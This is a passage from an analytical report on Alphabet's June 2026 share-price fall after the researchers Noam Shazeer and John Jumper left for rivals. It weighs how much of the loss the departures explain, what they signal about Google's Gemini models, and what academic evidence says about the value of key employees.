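If Thursday's loss was half a point, this example implies a loss of about 2 points on Monday. That is close to the estimate from the five companies and far below the full 5%. But the numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends on them. If investors had started at 10% instead of 1%, the chance would have risen to 36% and then to 74%, and Monday's loss would have been only about one and a half times Thursday's. The argument works best if investors had hardly considered the possibility before Shazeer left.

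The other reply is that investors reacted late. Shazeer posted on a Wednesday evening, a few hours after the Fed had unsettled the market. Many quarterly options and futures expired on Thursday, which Barchart warned may have exaggerated price movements. Some fund managers may have waited until the long weekend to consider what the news meant. But the news was already widely available by Thursday morning, when Cramer was discussing the move on television, and large investors usually act within minutes on simple news about a company this size.

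Measuring both sessions together avoids having to decide when investors reacted. From the close on 17 June to the close on 22 June, Alphabet fell 3.87%, while the five companies fell by an average of 0.68% and the group of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta by 1.90%. SpaceX also fell on the Thursday, and Alphabet's stake in it accounted for 0.47 points of Alphabet's fall over the two sessions. Excluding that effect, Alphabet fell 2.7 points more than the five companies and 1.5 points more than the group of three. Both gaps are somewhat larger than those for Monday alone, so slightly more of the fall can be put down to the departures on this measure.

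### Did the press fit a story to the fall?

Technology shares may have fallen for general reasons, and journalists may have picked the most interesting piece of Alphabet news to explain the fall. Reports on the same closing prices gave different causes. Briefing.com listed Jumper's departure first and concerns about AI spending second. Dolan attributed the falls at Alphabet and Amazon to interest rates, AI spending and rising debt, and did not mention the researchers.

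Briefing.com noted that Amazon's shares were weak "ahead of tomorrow's Prime Day event", the company's annual sale. Amazon had scheduled the sale in advance, and it normally brings in customers, so it is hard to see why it would have made the shares fall almost 5% the day before. If Amazon had lost a famous researcher that weekend, reporters would probably have blamed that instead.

*What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1989) examined this habit in the market as a whole. It listed the fifty largest one-day moves in the S&P index since 1946, with the explanation given for each in the next day's New York Times. A few had an obvious cause, such as the fall of 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. For most of the others, the cause the newspaper gave was not especially important, and reports from the surrounding days did not show why investors should have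 changed their minds about future profits or interest rates. When prices fell 6.73% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices".

Cutler and colleagues also measured how the market reacted to 49 major political, military and economic events between 1941 and 1987. Each was a lead story that the newspaper's business pages had described as important to investors. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days in the period. It fell 4.37% on the first trading day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. These are small reactions for such important events. After also testing economic news, they concluded that it was difficult to explain even half of the variation in share prices by public news about companies' underlying value.

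This evidence only partly supports the sceptic. Cutler and colleagues studied the whole market, and they accepted that many event studies had found clear reactions in individual shares to company announcements. Alphabet had such an announcement. It was the newest and most prominent news about the company that morning, and the shares fell fastest in the first hour of trading. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a large fall must have an equally large cause, or that the day's biggest headline was the cause.

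The economists suggested two ways in which prices could move a long way without much news. Investors may draw a different conclusion from facts they already have, which is roughly the late-reaction argument about Shazeer. They may also treat the price itself as information. Someone who sees Alphabet down 5% at 10:30 am may suppose that other people know something, and sell too. Jumper's resignation could have set off this kind of selling, and the shares could then have fallen further than anyone, on reflection, thought his departure justified.

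### A reasonable range

After removing the effect of the SpaceX stake, the more reliable comparisons attribute between 1.2 points of the fall (Monday alone, against Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) and 2.7 points (both sessions, against all five companies) to the departures. The comparison with the S&P 500 gives about 4 points, which is an upper limit because it still includes almost all of the selling of big AI spenders. The comparison with Amazon alone gives zero, which is too low because it relies on one company whose shares were probably giving up a gain from the day before.

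These figures still include any loss caused by the YouTube ruling, and the lower ones could be due entirely to chance. The departures most likely explain between 1 and 3 percentage points of the 5% fall, or about $45 billion to $135 billion of the $224 billion in market value that Alphabet lost on 22 June.

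## What did investors and analysts take the departures to say about Google's AI strategy?

Analysts disagreed about how much a resignation can reveal about a laboratory and whether Google needs the best AI model. Gil Luria, of the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought the resignations might show that Google was falling behind in AI. Morningstar kept its estimate of Alphabet's value because it thought the company had strengths that did not depend on the two researchers.

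### What can a resignation reveal?

Senior researchers at an AI laboratory know how well its unreleased models work, how much computing power each project will get and which projects its managers care about. Shareholders learn little of this until a product appears, so they look for signals in acts they can observe, such as a resignation.

The most important unknown for shareholders in June 2026 was how good Gemini 3.5 Pro would be. Google had announced the model in May and planned to release it in June. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher* reported insider rumours that the model would not match the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, thought it highly likely that the model would take first place or compete for it. As one of Gemini's leaders, Shazeer presumably knew which view was more accurate.

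His resignation is strong evidence of a weak model only if people who think well of their laboratory's prospects rarely leave it. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that the next Gemini model will disappoint. If it is weak, one of its leaders has a 10% chance of resigning before the release, and if it is strong, the chance is only 2%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new estimate after a resignation:

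**Chance of a weak model = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 56%**

The estimate rises from 20% to 56% because a resignation is five times as likely when the model is weak. But a rival about to hold its IPO might offer shares that could make a new employee very rich. If that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of leaving in either case, the chance becomes 20% when the model is weak and 12% when it isn't, and the estimate rises only to 29%. An unusually high salary or a more interesting job elsewhere weakens the evidence in the same way, since it gives people a reason to leave a healthy laboratory.

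| Invented example | Before any resignation | After one | After two with independent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reason to leave | 20% | 56% | 86% |
| Rival about to hold an IPO | 20% | 29% | 41% |

The last column is based on the assumption that nothing connects the two resignations except the quality of Google's models. If Jumper had left because Shazeer did, investors would have learned almost nothing new from his departure. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) warned that one major departure can set off others. Jumper is unlikely to have left for that reason, because he announced his move only two days after Shazeer did, and senior researchers usually need longer than that to agree a new job.

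A shared outside cause is more plausible. Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June and OpenAI announced its own filing on 8 June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Both companies could therefore offer shares that might soon be easy to sell, and both researchers received their offers at roughly the same time. If the IPOs drew both of them away, investors who saw two separate warnings about Gemini were wrong to treat the departures as independent.

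A departure is also weaker evidence of a weak model if many other people could have made the same headline. Suppose Google had 30 researchers famous enough for their resignations to be news, each with the probabilities in the first version of the example. The chance that at least one of them left would be 45% with a strong model and 96% with a weak one. News that some famous researcher had left Google would then be only about twice as likely with a weak model as with a strong one, instead of five times as likely. This objection applies more to Jumper than to Shazeer, because an investor worried about Gemini would already have had reason to watch Shazeer.

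### Why might Shazeer and Jumper have left?

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had given a reason for leaving, so commentators could only guess at their motives. Axios said that top researchers generally weigh money, access to computing power, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. Of these, computing power and the chances of leading bear most directly on Google's AI strategy.

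Money was the simplest explanation for the departures. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about a fifth of Alphabet's market value, and shares in a smaller company have more room to multiply. A researcher who gives up Alphabet shares for a rival's probably expects the rival's to rise faster, but may still expect Alphabet to do well.

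Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, doubted that money was the main reason for the departures. Both researchers were already very well paid, and Google had probably given them the special early-vesting share options it used to stop rivals from hiring its best people. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and thought he would leave only for a better scientific opportunity, which Kahn considered much worse news for Google DeepMind than a departure over money. That judgement rests on Kahn's impression of Jumper's character, and Kahn did not know Shazeer.

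The new jobs also suited them. Shazeer co-invented the Transformer and would again work on model architecture, while Jumper was joining a company that wanted to do more in biology. That would explain their leaving even if Google's next model were excellent.

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current and one former DeepMind employees. They attributed the wave of departures to aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at being behind, and a rush to join laboratories before their IPOs. One engineer described months of 60-hour weeks and said people were burning out. The interviews date from August, after more researchers had left, and the employees did not claim to know what Shazeer or Jumper had been thinking. Of the causes they gave, only the frustration at being behind supports the view that insiders thought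 Google's models were weak.

Some people leave an AI laboratory for reasons unrelated to its models. Nolan reported that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned the same month over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Turner explained his decision in a public post, so nobody had to guess whether it was related to the quality of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

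### The view that Google was falling behind

Luria told reporters that the departures were "raising the concern that Google is losing the war for talent", according to Quartz. Luria also linked them to Google's models, saying in ChannelNews' *Alphabet Shares Slide As Top AI Talent Departs For Rivals* that Google had led "for a few weeks last year", which helped investors see it as a winner in AI, but had since "fallen off".

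Luria leaves out a more recent success. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) ranked Google's model first on the testing company's overall index in February 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's best model and at less than half the cost to run. Google had therefore lost its lead within the previous four months. Having regained first place once, Google may do so again, although the speed of the change also shows that a lead of a few months is worth little.

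Dan Ives, of the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called Jumper's departure a "big loss for Google" and said there was "no way to sugarcoat" it. This is a weaker claim than Luria's, because a company can lose someone very valuable while its strategy remains sound. Ives's remark alone gives investors no reason to expect a worse Gemini.

Kahn offered the most detailed criticism of Google itself. Before leaving in 2021, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that described Google as too bureaucratic, slow and afraid of risk to compete with smaller companies. Current and former employees told Kahn that these criticisms still applied. If Shazeer agreed, he left for the same reasons both times, and the $2.7 billion deal that brought him back had not fixed the problem.

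Kahn also thought Google was releasing models too slowly. Gemini 3.5 Pro was due about four months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in that time Anthropic had released two significant updates to its Opus models and a new class of model, Mythos. This comparison is fair for Google's largest models, but it leaves out Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model that Google released in May.

Kahn reported a sense that science had become less important at Google DeepMind than it had been just before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. DeepMind still had a large team applying AI to science and had recently built a Gemini-powered assistant for researchers. But someone like Jumper might reasonably have expected managers to give chatbots and coding tools priority for computing power.

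### How did Gemini rank in June 2026?

Public rankings gave investors some evidence of Google's position, but that position varied between rankings. Kahn wrote that Google's best models were often outside the top five, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies including Zhipu AI and MiniMax. But MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth and Gemini 3.5 Flash seventh on the Artificial Analysis index on 7 June, with models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba between them.

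Nine days later, the day before Shazeer's announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index. The new version gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, for instance to complete an office job on a computer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) had already called this kind of work a relative weakness of Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the old version and 10 points behind on the new one, although neither model had changed.

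| Ranking | Date (2026) | Leading model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, older version | 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First, by 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis index, older version | 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8, with 61.4 | Fourth, with 57.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, new version | 16 June | Claude Fable 5, with 60; Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, was the best one available | 46 |
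| Users' votes on Arena | 16 June | Claude Fable 5, with 1510 | Fourth, with 1505 |

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but customers could not use it because Anthropic had disabled it after the American government imposed export controls. On the new index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 44, two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, may have done better. FutureSearch put it at roughly 50 in its default setting, which would place Google about six points behind Opus 4.8 instead of ten.

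Ordinary users saw much less difference. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) gives the scores in the table, with Gemini 3.5 Flash fifth on 1504. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the five-point gap between the leader and Gemini 3.1 Pro means that users would prefer the leader in just under 51% of votes. Local AI Master (2026) lists a different leader and puts Gemini 3.1 Pro third. Neither AI Updates nor Local AI Master is the official source, but both place Gemini near the top.

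Google's models were also fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.6 minutes per task on the new Artificial Analysis index, compared with 3.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. Speed matters to a company that wants to add AI to products with billions of users, even if another model does better on long programming tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash also had the highest score yet on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, when it appeared in May.

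Luria was therefore right that Google no longer led, and the gap was widest in the agentic work that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to businesses. But investors could have read all of these rankings before either researcher resigned, so the resignations could lower the share price only by changing what investors expected from later models. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* described the resignations as a "roadmap-confidence risk" rather than a measurable slowdown.

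### Does Google need the best model?

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, saw the resignations as part of an industry-wide bidding war and did not think they meant Google was doing less in AI. Jefferies kept its buy recommendation on the shares, citing Alphabet's AI investments, its growing cloud business and the chips it designs itself, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Stock Drops 5% on AI Talent Departures; Jefferies Upholds $445 Target*.

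Thill's view had some support, since OpenAI also lost a prominent employee that week, when Barret Zoph left the company for the second time. But Shazeer's departure was still meaningful despite the bidding war, because he left even though Google had money, computing power and a strong incentive to keep him. If Google kept losing such contests, investors would have reason to worry even if every laboratory was overpaying.

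Morningstar argued that investors were focusing too much on Gemini. It thought Alphabet's own chips, data centres, cloud business, energy supplier, Search and YouTube could each save the company money or bring in revenue. It said OpenAI and Anthropic had to make sales immediately, while Alphabet could wait years for projects such as robotics and nuclear fusion. On this view, Google only has to keep Gemini competitive, mostly to support its advertising business.

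Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, made a similar distinction in August, telling Nolan that having the best model was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic but that Google could do very well without it. The argument is strongest for Search, where people already use Google and few compare AI models before typing a question. It is weaker for programming tools and for models rented directly to businesses, because customers for these can change supplier when a better model appears.

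Alphabet's results seemed to support the optimists. Two days before the fall, Liverance (2026) wrote in *Google Losing Top AI Executive Is 'The Most Significant AI Talent Move'* that the company did not appear to be losing the AI race. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue had grown by 63% to $20.03 billion, and the value of its signed but unfulfilled contracts had nearly doubled to over $460 billion. Monthly users of the paid business version of Gemini had risen by 40% in one quarter. Liverance thought the real danger was that other researchers would follow Shazeer.

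These figures cover January to March, before the resignations, and Google had the highest-ranked model in the world for part of that time. They cannot show whether customers would stay if Gemini remained several points behind for a year. Most cloud contracts also run long enough that any losses would appear slowly.

Kahn accepted much of the optimists' argument. Google could probably rely on its huge number of users as long as its models roughly matched its rivals', so it could play "not to lose". Its defenders told Kahn that it also had profits to protect and a duty not to take needless risks with shareholders' money. But Kahn concluded that a company content with a competitive model would struggle to keep ambitious researchers, who want to build the best one.

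If Kahn is right, the resignations may have been better evidence about Google's ambitions than about its profits. Shazeer could have left because Google was too cautious for him, while shareholders still benefited from that caution. The danger for shareholders was that a laboratory without its most ambitious people might fall behind after a few years.

### Did the two resignations carry the same message?

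Shazeer and Jumper did different work, though most commentators treated them as a pair. Shazeer helped lead Gemini, so he was far better placed than Jumper to know how good its next version was, and his move to OpenAI strengthened one of Google's main competitors.

Jumper was best known for his work on proteins. His departure could mean that Google DeepMind had become a worse place to do science, as Kahn suggested, without meaning that Gemini was in trouble. He may also have finished what he came to do. DeepMind later dissolved the AlphaFold team, and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* explained that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. Only a third possibility, that he preferred Claude to Gemini as a tool for science, would have given investors much information about Gemini.

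Together, the two departures support a broader claim about Google's ability to keep its staff. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* noted that Shazeer left despite a reported multibillion-dollar deal and Jumper despite a Nobel Prize. An investor who believed that Google could no longer keep anyone with money or prestige had reason to expect more resignations, regardless of the state of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

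### Does Alphabet's stake in Anthropic make up for losing Jumper?

Alphabet owned a large stake in Anthropic, the company Jumper was joining, so its shareholders would still benefit in part from his work there. Data Center Dynamics reported that court documents from 2025 showed Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Google's agreement with Anthropic capped the stake at 15% and gave Google no voting rights or board seat. In early June, Fortune (2026) valued the stake at roughly $135 billion, or 3% of Alphabet's market value.

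The final prospectus that Anthropic published for investors before its IPO gave a more precise figure. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited it as showing that Google held 13.4% of Anthropic after the November sale. The stake was worth about $147 billion at the IPO price and still carried no vote. It included about $10 billion of shares that Google bought alongside the IPO. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the 13.7% projection from an earlier filing.

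Alphabet's 14% stake in Anthropic is too small to offset much of the loss. If Jumper's move took a certain amount of value from Alphabet and added the same amount to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover about 14 cents of every dollar. The departures probably accounted for between $45 billion and $135 billion of Monday's loss. For Alphabet to recover that through its stake, Anthropic's value would have to rise by between $320 billion, a third of its value in June, and $960 billion, which would have doubled it. Nobody suggested that hiring Jumper had raised Anthropic's value by even a third.

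The stake gave Alphabet no protection against Shazeer's move, since a stronger OpenAI would, if anything, make Anthropic less valuable. MarketWatch's *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund* (2026) also pointed out that gains on such investments exist only on paper until the owner sells. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told MarketWatch that the gains were still "real value".

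Morningstar's argument depends more on Alphabet's sales to Anthropic. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and Google also sells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee. Parameter reported in June that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. According to Lichtenberg, the final prospectus gives a lower minimum of about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. The larger figure may include spending that Anthropic planned but was not bound to make.

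The guaranteed minimum is about $17 billion a year, roughly a fifth of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in early 2026. Morningstar saw this as a way for Alphabet to depend less on Gemini. If businesses chose Claude instead, Google would still earn money from the computers that ran it.

This advantage protects Google's cloud business more than its AI strategy. Google would probably keep more of a customer's spending if the customer chose Gemini. Anthropic can also divide its future orders among several suppliers, and it had committed at least $110 billion to Amazon. In its prospectus, Anthropic described Google, Amazon and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and warned that the resulting conflicts of interest were hard to foresee. A researcher who improves Claude therefore helps Google rent out computers but makes Gemini harder to sell.

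### What did analysts and fund managers do?

Analysts said a lot about the resignations but hardly changed their price targets, which are the prices they expect a share to reach, usually within a year. The average target for Alphabet was around $433 on 18 June, according to TIKR's *Wall Street Keeps Raising Its Alphabet Target While the Stock Slips*. It had risen from roughly $381 in March. After the departures, when the shares cost $337.39, TIKR put the average at about $430.

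If analysts had decided that the departures permanently reduced Alphabet's value by 1% to 3%, their average price target should have fallen by about $4 to $13. It changed by about $3, which may be just rounding. The shares had fallen much further, so the average target went from 18% above the share price to 27% above it. By mid-September, Google Finance's average was $428.88, but it covered 28 analysts, fewer than TIKR's, and the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

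| Analyst or group | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Average in TIKR's data | About $433 | About $430 |
| Morningstar (fair value) | $433 | $433 |
| Jefferies | $445 | $445 |

These steady targets don't prove that the sellers were wrong. Of the 63 ratings TIKR counted on 18 June, 56 were "buy", seven were "hold" and none were "sell". Analysts this optimistic are unlikely to change their minds over a weekend, and many wait for quarterly results before revising a target. Their forecasts also depend heavily on Google's existing business. The investment bank Piper Sandler, for example, published an analysis of the AI features in Google Search when it raised its target from $425 to $445 on 1 June, according to the Miami Herald's *5-star analyst raises Google stock price target on key move*.

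The press quoted fund managers much less often than analysts. Wagner of Aptus described Monday's fall as part of a wider retreat from heavy AI spenders and did not treat it as a judgement on Google's researchers.

Other investors may have had no view about Google's AI lab. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Analyst Observations* (2026), which bases its advice on share-price charts, blamed the fall on Jumper's departure but told clients "don't panic for now" and advised them to watch whether the price held in the mid-$340s. The Motley Fool's *Is AI Genius John Jumper Worth $250 Billion?* (2026) noted that the shares had been unusually expensive before they fell. An investor who already thought the shares were expensive could have sold on the news without believing that either resignation revealed anything about Gemini.

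## Can the loss of one or two researchers be worth this much?

Four days after the fall, The Motley Fool asked in a headline whether Jumper was worth $250 billion. Dividing that loss between Jumper and Shazeer gives $125 billion each, but their departures probably account for only $45 billion to $135 billion of it, an average of $22 billion to $68 billion per person. Even the lower average is about eight times what Google reportedly paid for the entire Character.AI deal.

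### What does the fall in the share price measure?

A company's shares may fall after someone resigns because the company has lost that person's future work, because a competitor has gained it, or because the resignation suggests the company was already in trouble. Only the lost work and the competitor's gain count towards the person's worth. If Gemini 3.5 Pro was going to disappoint, for example, it would probably have done so even if Shazeer had stayed at Google, and shareholders would have taken the loss when the model came out.

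*Difference Makers*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides on valuing key employees, defines a person's value as the value of the business with that person minus its value without them. In an invented example, Alphabet is worth $4,500 billion with a certain researcher, $4,490 billion with the likely replacement, and $4,485 billion if the researcher also joins a competitor, so the researcher is worth $15 billion to Alphabet. But if investors also take the resignation as a sign that the next model is weak, they may cut the company's value to $4,455 billion, a fall of $45 billion, or three times the researcher's value.

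Suppose the two men would have stayed five more years and investors require a return of 9% a year. For their work to be worth the full $224 billion that Alphabet lost, it would have had to add about $58 billion of cash a year, nearly four-fifths of the company's free cash flow in 2025. Even a value of $45 billion would require $11.6 billion a year. But the benefits of research can outlast the researcher's employment. If they lasted twenty years, $4.9 billion a year would justify $45 billion. That is a lot to expect from two people, but it isn't absurd for a company of Alphabet's size.

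### What have companies paid for AI researchers?

The best available price for Shazeer is the $2.7 billion Character.AI deal, though that is too high because the deal covered more than his return. Pay offers to other researchers were smaller. In July 2025, Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, more than $200 million over several years. Meta also reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over six years, although it disputed that description. This was one of the largest offers reported that year. The $125 billion figure is more than 80 times Tulloch's reported offer and 46 times the Character.AI deal.

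Such a gap alone does not prove the larger figure wrong, because a share price reflects what is left for shareholders after the company pays its staff. Shareholders lose money when an employee leaves only if the employee was worth more than they were paid. If Google had paid Shazeer exactly what his work was worth, his departure would have cost shareholders nothing, since the company would have saved as much in pay as it lost in work.

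A researcher might be paid less than they are worth for several reasons. Google only has to match the next-best offer, and few other companies have enough chips and users to make equally good use of a new model design. It must also agree on the pay before anyone knows which ideas will work. A huge salary for one person encourages colleagues to ask for more, so matching an offer may cost Google much more than the offer itself.

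Economists have tried to measure how much of the value executives create goes to them as pay. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) compared the share price reaction to an executive's sudden death with the executive's extra pay, meaning the amount above what a replacement would normally earn over the years the executive was expected to stay. For each additional dollar of extra pay, shareholders lost about 41 cents more when the executive died. Executives had therefore been receiving about 71% of the extra value they created ($1 of every $1.41), and chief executives 65%.

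Other methods give much lower shares. Nguyen and Nielsen cite Terviö (2008), who put the chief executive's share at about 20%, and Gabaix and Landier (2008), who put it at 2%. The table applies each estimate to Shazeer and generously treats the whole $2.7 billion as his extra pay.

| Estimate | Share of extra value that the employee keeps | Implied loss to shareholders if Shazeer leaves |
|---|---|---|
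| Nguyen and Nielsen | 71% | $1.1 billion |
| Terviö | 20% | $10.8 billion |
| Gabaix and Landier | 2% | $132 billion |

The 2% estimate fits Shazeer poorly, though it would justify the $125 billion figure. It comes from a model in which the best chief executives differ very little in ability, so the model doesn't support the idea that losing one person could cost a company 3% of its value. Competition for AI researchers was also intense, so if several rich companies had believed that Shazeer could earn them $100 billion, one of them would probably have bid his price above $2.7 billion.

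If Shazeer's departure was going to cost shareholders $60 billion, it would also have made sense for Google to outbid OpenAI in 2026, and it could easily have afforded to offer him another $5 billion. The Motley Fool thought that pay was probably not why either researcher left, and that managers may have let them go partly to make room for new talent. If no amount of money would have kept them, the offers they turned down are little evidence of their value to Google. But if managers chose not to make a very large offer, they presumably thought the loss would be much smaller than the fall in the share price implied.

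A loss of a few billion dollars from Shazeer's departure fits easily with what Google paid for him, and $10 billion is possible. Jumper's value is harder to estimate because there is no comparable deal for him, but he did not lead Gemini, and there is no obvious reason to put his value above Shazeer's.

### How do shares react when executives die or change jobs?

Sudden deaths are useful for studying what one person is worth to a company because they usually give investors no other news about its prospects and don't give a competitor a new employee. The change in the share price therefore mostly reflects the difference in value, after pay, between the person who died and the likely replacement, plus the cost of the disruption.

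Nguyen and Nielsen collected 149 sudden deaths of top executives at American companies between 1991 and 2008, excluding cases where the company had other important news within a day. The shares' abnormal return over three trading days averaged −1.22%, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The shares did better than expected in 63 cases, which suggests that investors thought the company would be better off with someone else or had been paying the executive too much.

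*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1980 and 2012. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was −1.72%, but reactions varied widely. Over four days, the shares fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Companies with the worst share price reactions were 8.5 percentage points more likely than similar companies to fail within three years, while those with the best reactions were 5.7 points less likely to. Investors can evidently judge a chief executive's value reasonably well, so it would be wrong to dismiss Alphabet's fall as mere emotion.

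But Alphabet is much larger than the companies in these studies. The average company in Nguyen and Nielsen's sample was worth $1.5 billion, so a fall of 1.22% cost its shareholders about $18 million. The same percentage of Alphabet's value is $55 billion. Jenter and colleagues found that the abnormal return over four days was −6.7% in the smallest third of companies but +1.6% in the largest third. *Key Man Insurance* (Chandy, Davidson and colleagues, 1986) examined 127 deaths of key executives at companies listed on the two main New York exchanges and also found little effect on the share price.

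The loss could be larger at Alphabet than at a small company, because an improvement to Gemini can reach billions of users at little extra cost, so the same idea is worth more there. But a large company also has more people who can take over the work, and much of its income comes from products that the departing researcher didn't work on. The evidence on executives suggests that these protections usually outweigh the effect of greater reach.

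Moves to another company are closer to what happened at Google. Hayes and Schaefer (1999), in *How much are differences in managerial ability worth?*, compared managers who left for a new job with managers who died suddenly. They reasoned that other companies try to hire the best managers, while sudden death is unrelated to ability, so a company should lose more when a manager is hired away. After they allowed for age and tenure, the average abnormal return was −1.51% when a manager left for another company and +3.82% when a manager died.

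The gap of 5.33 points, which at face value means that able managers are worth a great deal, comes from a sample with only 28 deaths of chief executives, according to Jenter and colleagues. The two larger studies found that shares fell after a death, by averages of 1.22% and 1.72%. Those falls are close to the average of 1.51% that Hayes and Schaefer found for managers hired away. The studies cover different companies and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that shares usually fall much further when a manager joins another company than when one dies.

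| Study | Event | Cases | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Schaefer | Manager leaves for another company | 158 | −1.51% |
| Hayes and Schaefer | Manager dies suddenly | 28 | +3.82% |
| Nguyen and Nielsen | Top executive dies suddenly | 149 | −1.22% |
| Jenter and colleagues | Chief executive dies suddenly | 152 | −1.72% |

The figure of 158 moves comes from *Information Transfer Effects of Senior Executives’ Migrations and Subsequent Write-offs* (Nam and Ronen, 2005). Only 29 of the managers who moved were already chief executives. The other 129 became chief executives at the company that hired them, so most of the sample had been senior people below the top job, as Shazeer and Jumper were.

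Nam and Ronen also found that shares in the company losing an executive fell and shares in the company hiring them rose, with a larger rise when the executive came from the same industry. This supports the idea that investors think something valuable moves with the executive. But for at least two years afterwards, the companies that had lost executives did better than others in their industry in both profits and share returns. Losing a sought-after executive may be a sign that a company has good people, and it does not usually mark the start of a decline.

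The same test was impossible in June 2026 because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. Without a share price for the company that gained each researcher, nobody could separate the effect of the talent transfer on Alphabet's shares from the effect of bad news about Google.

### What happens when a company loses a researcher?

Studies of scientists and inventors are a better guide than studies of executives to the work that Google lost when Shazeer and Jumper left. A chief executive's decisions affect the whole company at once, while a researcher's work may take years to reach a product. A researcher may also know something that no colleague does.

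Only one of the studies links highly trained employees directly to share prices. In *Key Human Capital*, Israelsen and Yonker (2017) identified companies that depended on a few people by their "key man" life insurance, which pays the company if a particular employee dies. The most exposed companies lost 8% of their value after announcing that a key employee was leaving. These employees were four times as likely as top managers to hold a PhD, so the result probably applies to researchers better than the studies of chief executives do. But the companies were small, young and growing fast, so they are more like a start-up such as Character.AI, which lost Shazeer in 2024, than like Alphabet.

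The most careful evidence on lost work comes from academic science. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and 5,267 of their co-authors. They compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. After the death, the co-authors' output of papers, weighted by the journal's standing, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

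The eminent scientists had an average of 47 co-authors each in the data. If all 47 lost 5% to 8% of their output, the combined loss was roughly what two to four of them would normally produce. Losing a star therefore reduces output several times as much as losing an ordinary researcher, even before counting the star's own papers. But a laboratory with thousands of researchers would not lose several percent of its output this way.

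Azoulay and colleagues also tested why output fell. Co-authors who worked on topics closely related to the dead scientist's suffered more than others, but co-authors of scientists with good connections to funding bodies did not, so the main loss seems to have been a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, similarly found that high-quality work declined significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the scientist who died. This evidence suggests that Shazeer's departure would mainly harm the people designing Gemini's architecture, and that Jumper's would most affect protein research.

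The fall in output became statistically significant only after three or four years, partly because colleagues could keep working on the star's last ideas. AI research moves faster than biology, so the delay at Google would probably be shorter. Still, good results from Google in the first few months would not prove that the departures did no harm.

Companies seem to cope better than universities do. In *Filling the Gap* (2022), Poege, Gaessler and colleagues used German employment and patent records to study 845 inventors who died unexpectedly while working full-time. The inventors' collaborators afterwards produced somewhat fewer patents overall, but those who worked for the same employer showed no decline. These coworkers were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think the employer needed these coworkers more after the death, so they could bargain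 for better jobs and more resources.

This is encouraging for Google, which had many experienced researchers ready to take over. But unlike a researcher who dies, one who joins a competitor can recruit former colleagues, so the people Google most needs to keep may be the most likely to receive offers. The departing researcher also takes their knowledge to the new job, and former colleagues often keep exchanging ideas. In a competitive field, that exchange may help the new employer more than the old one.

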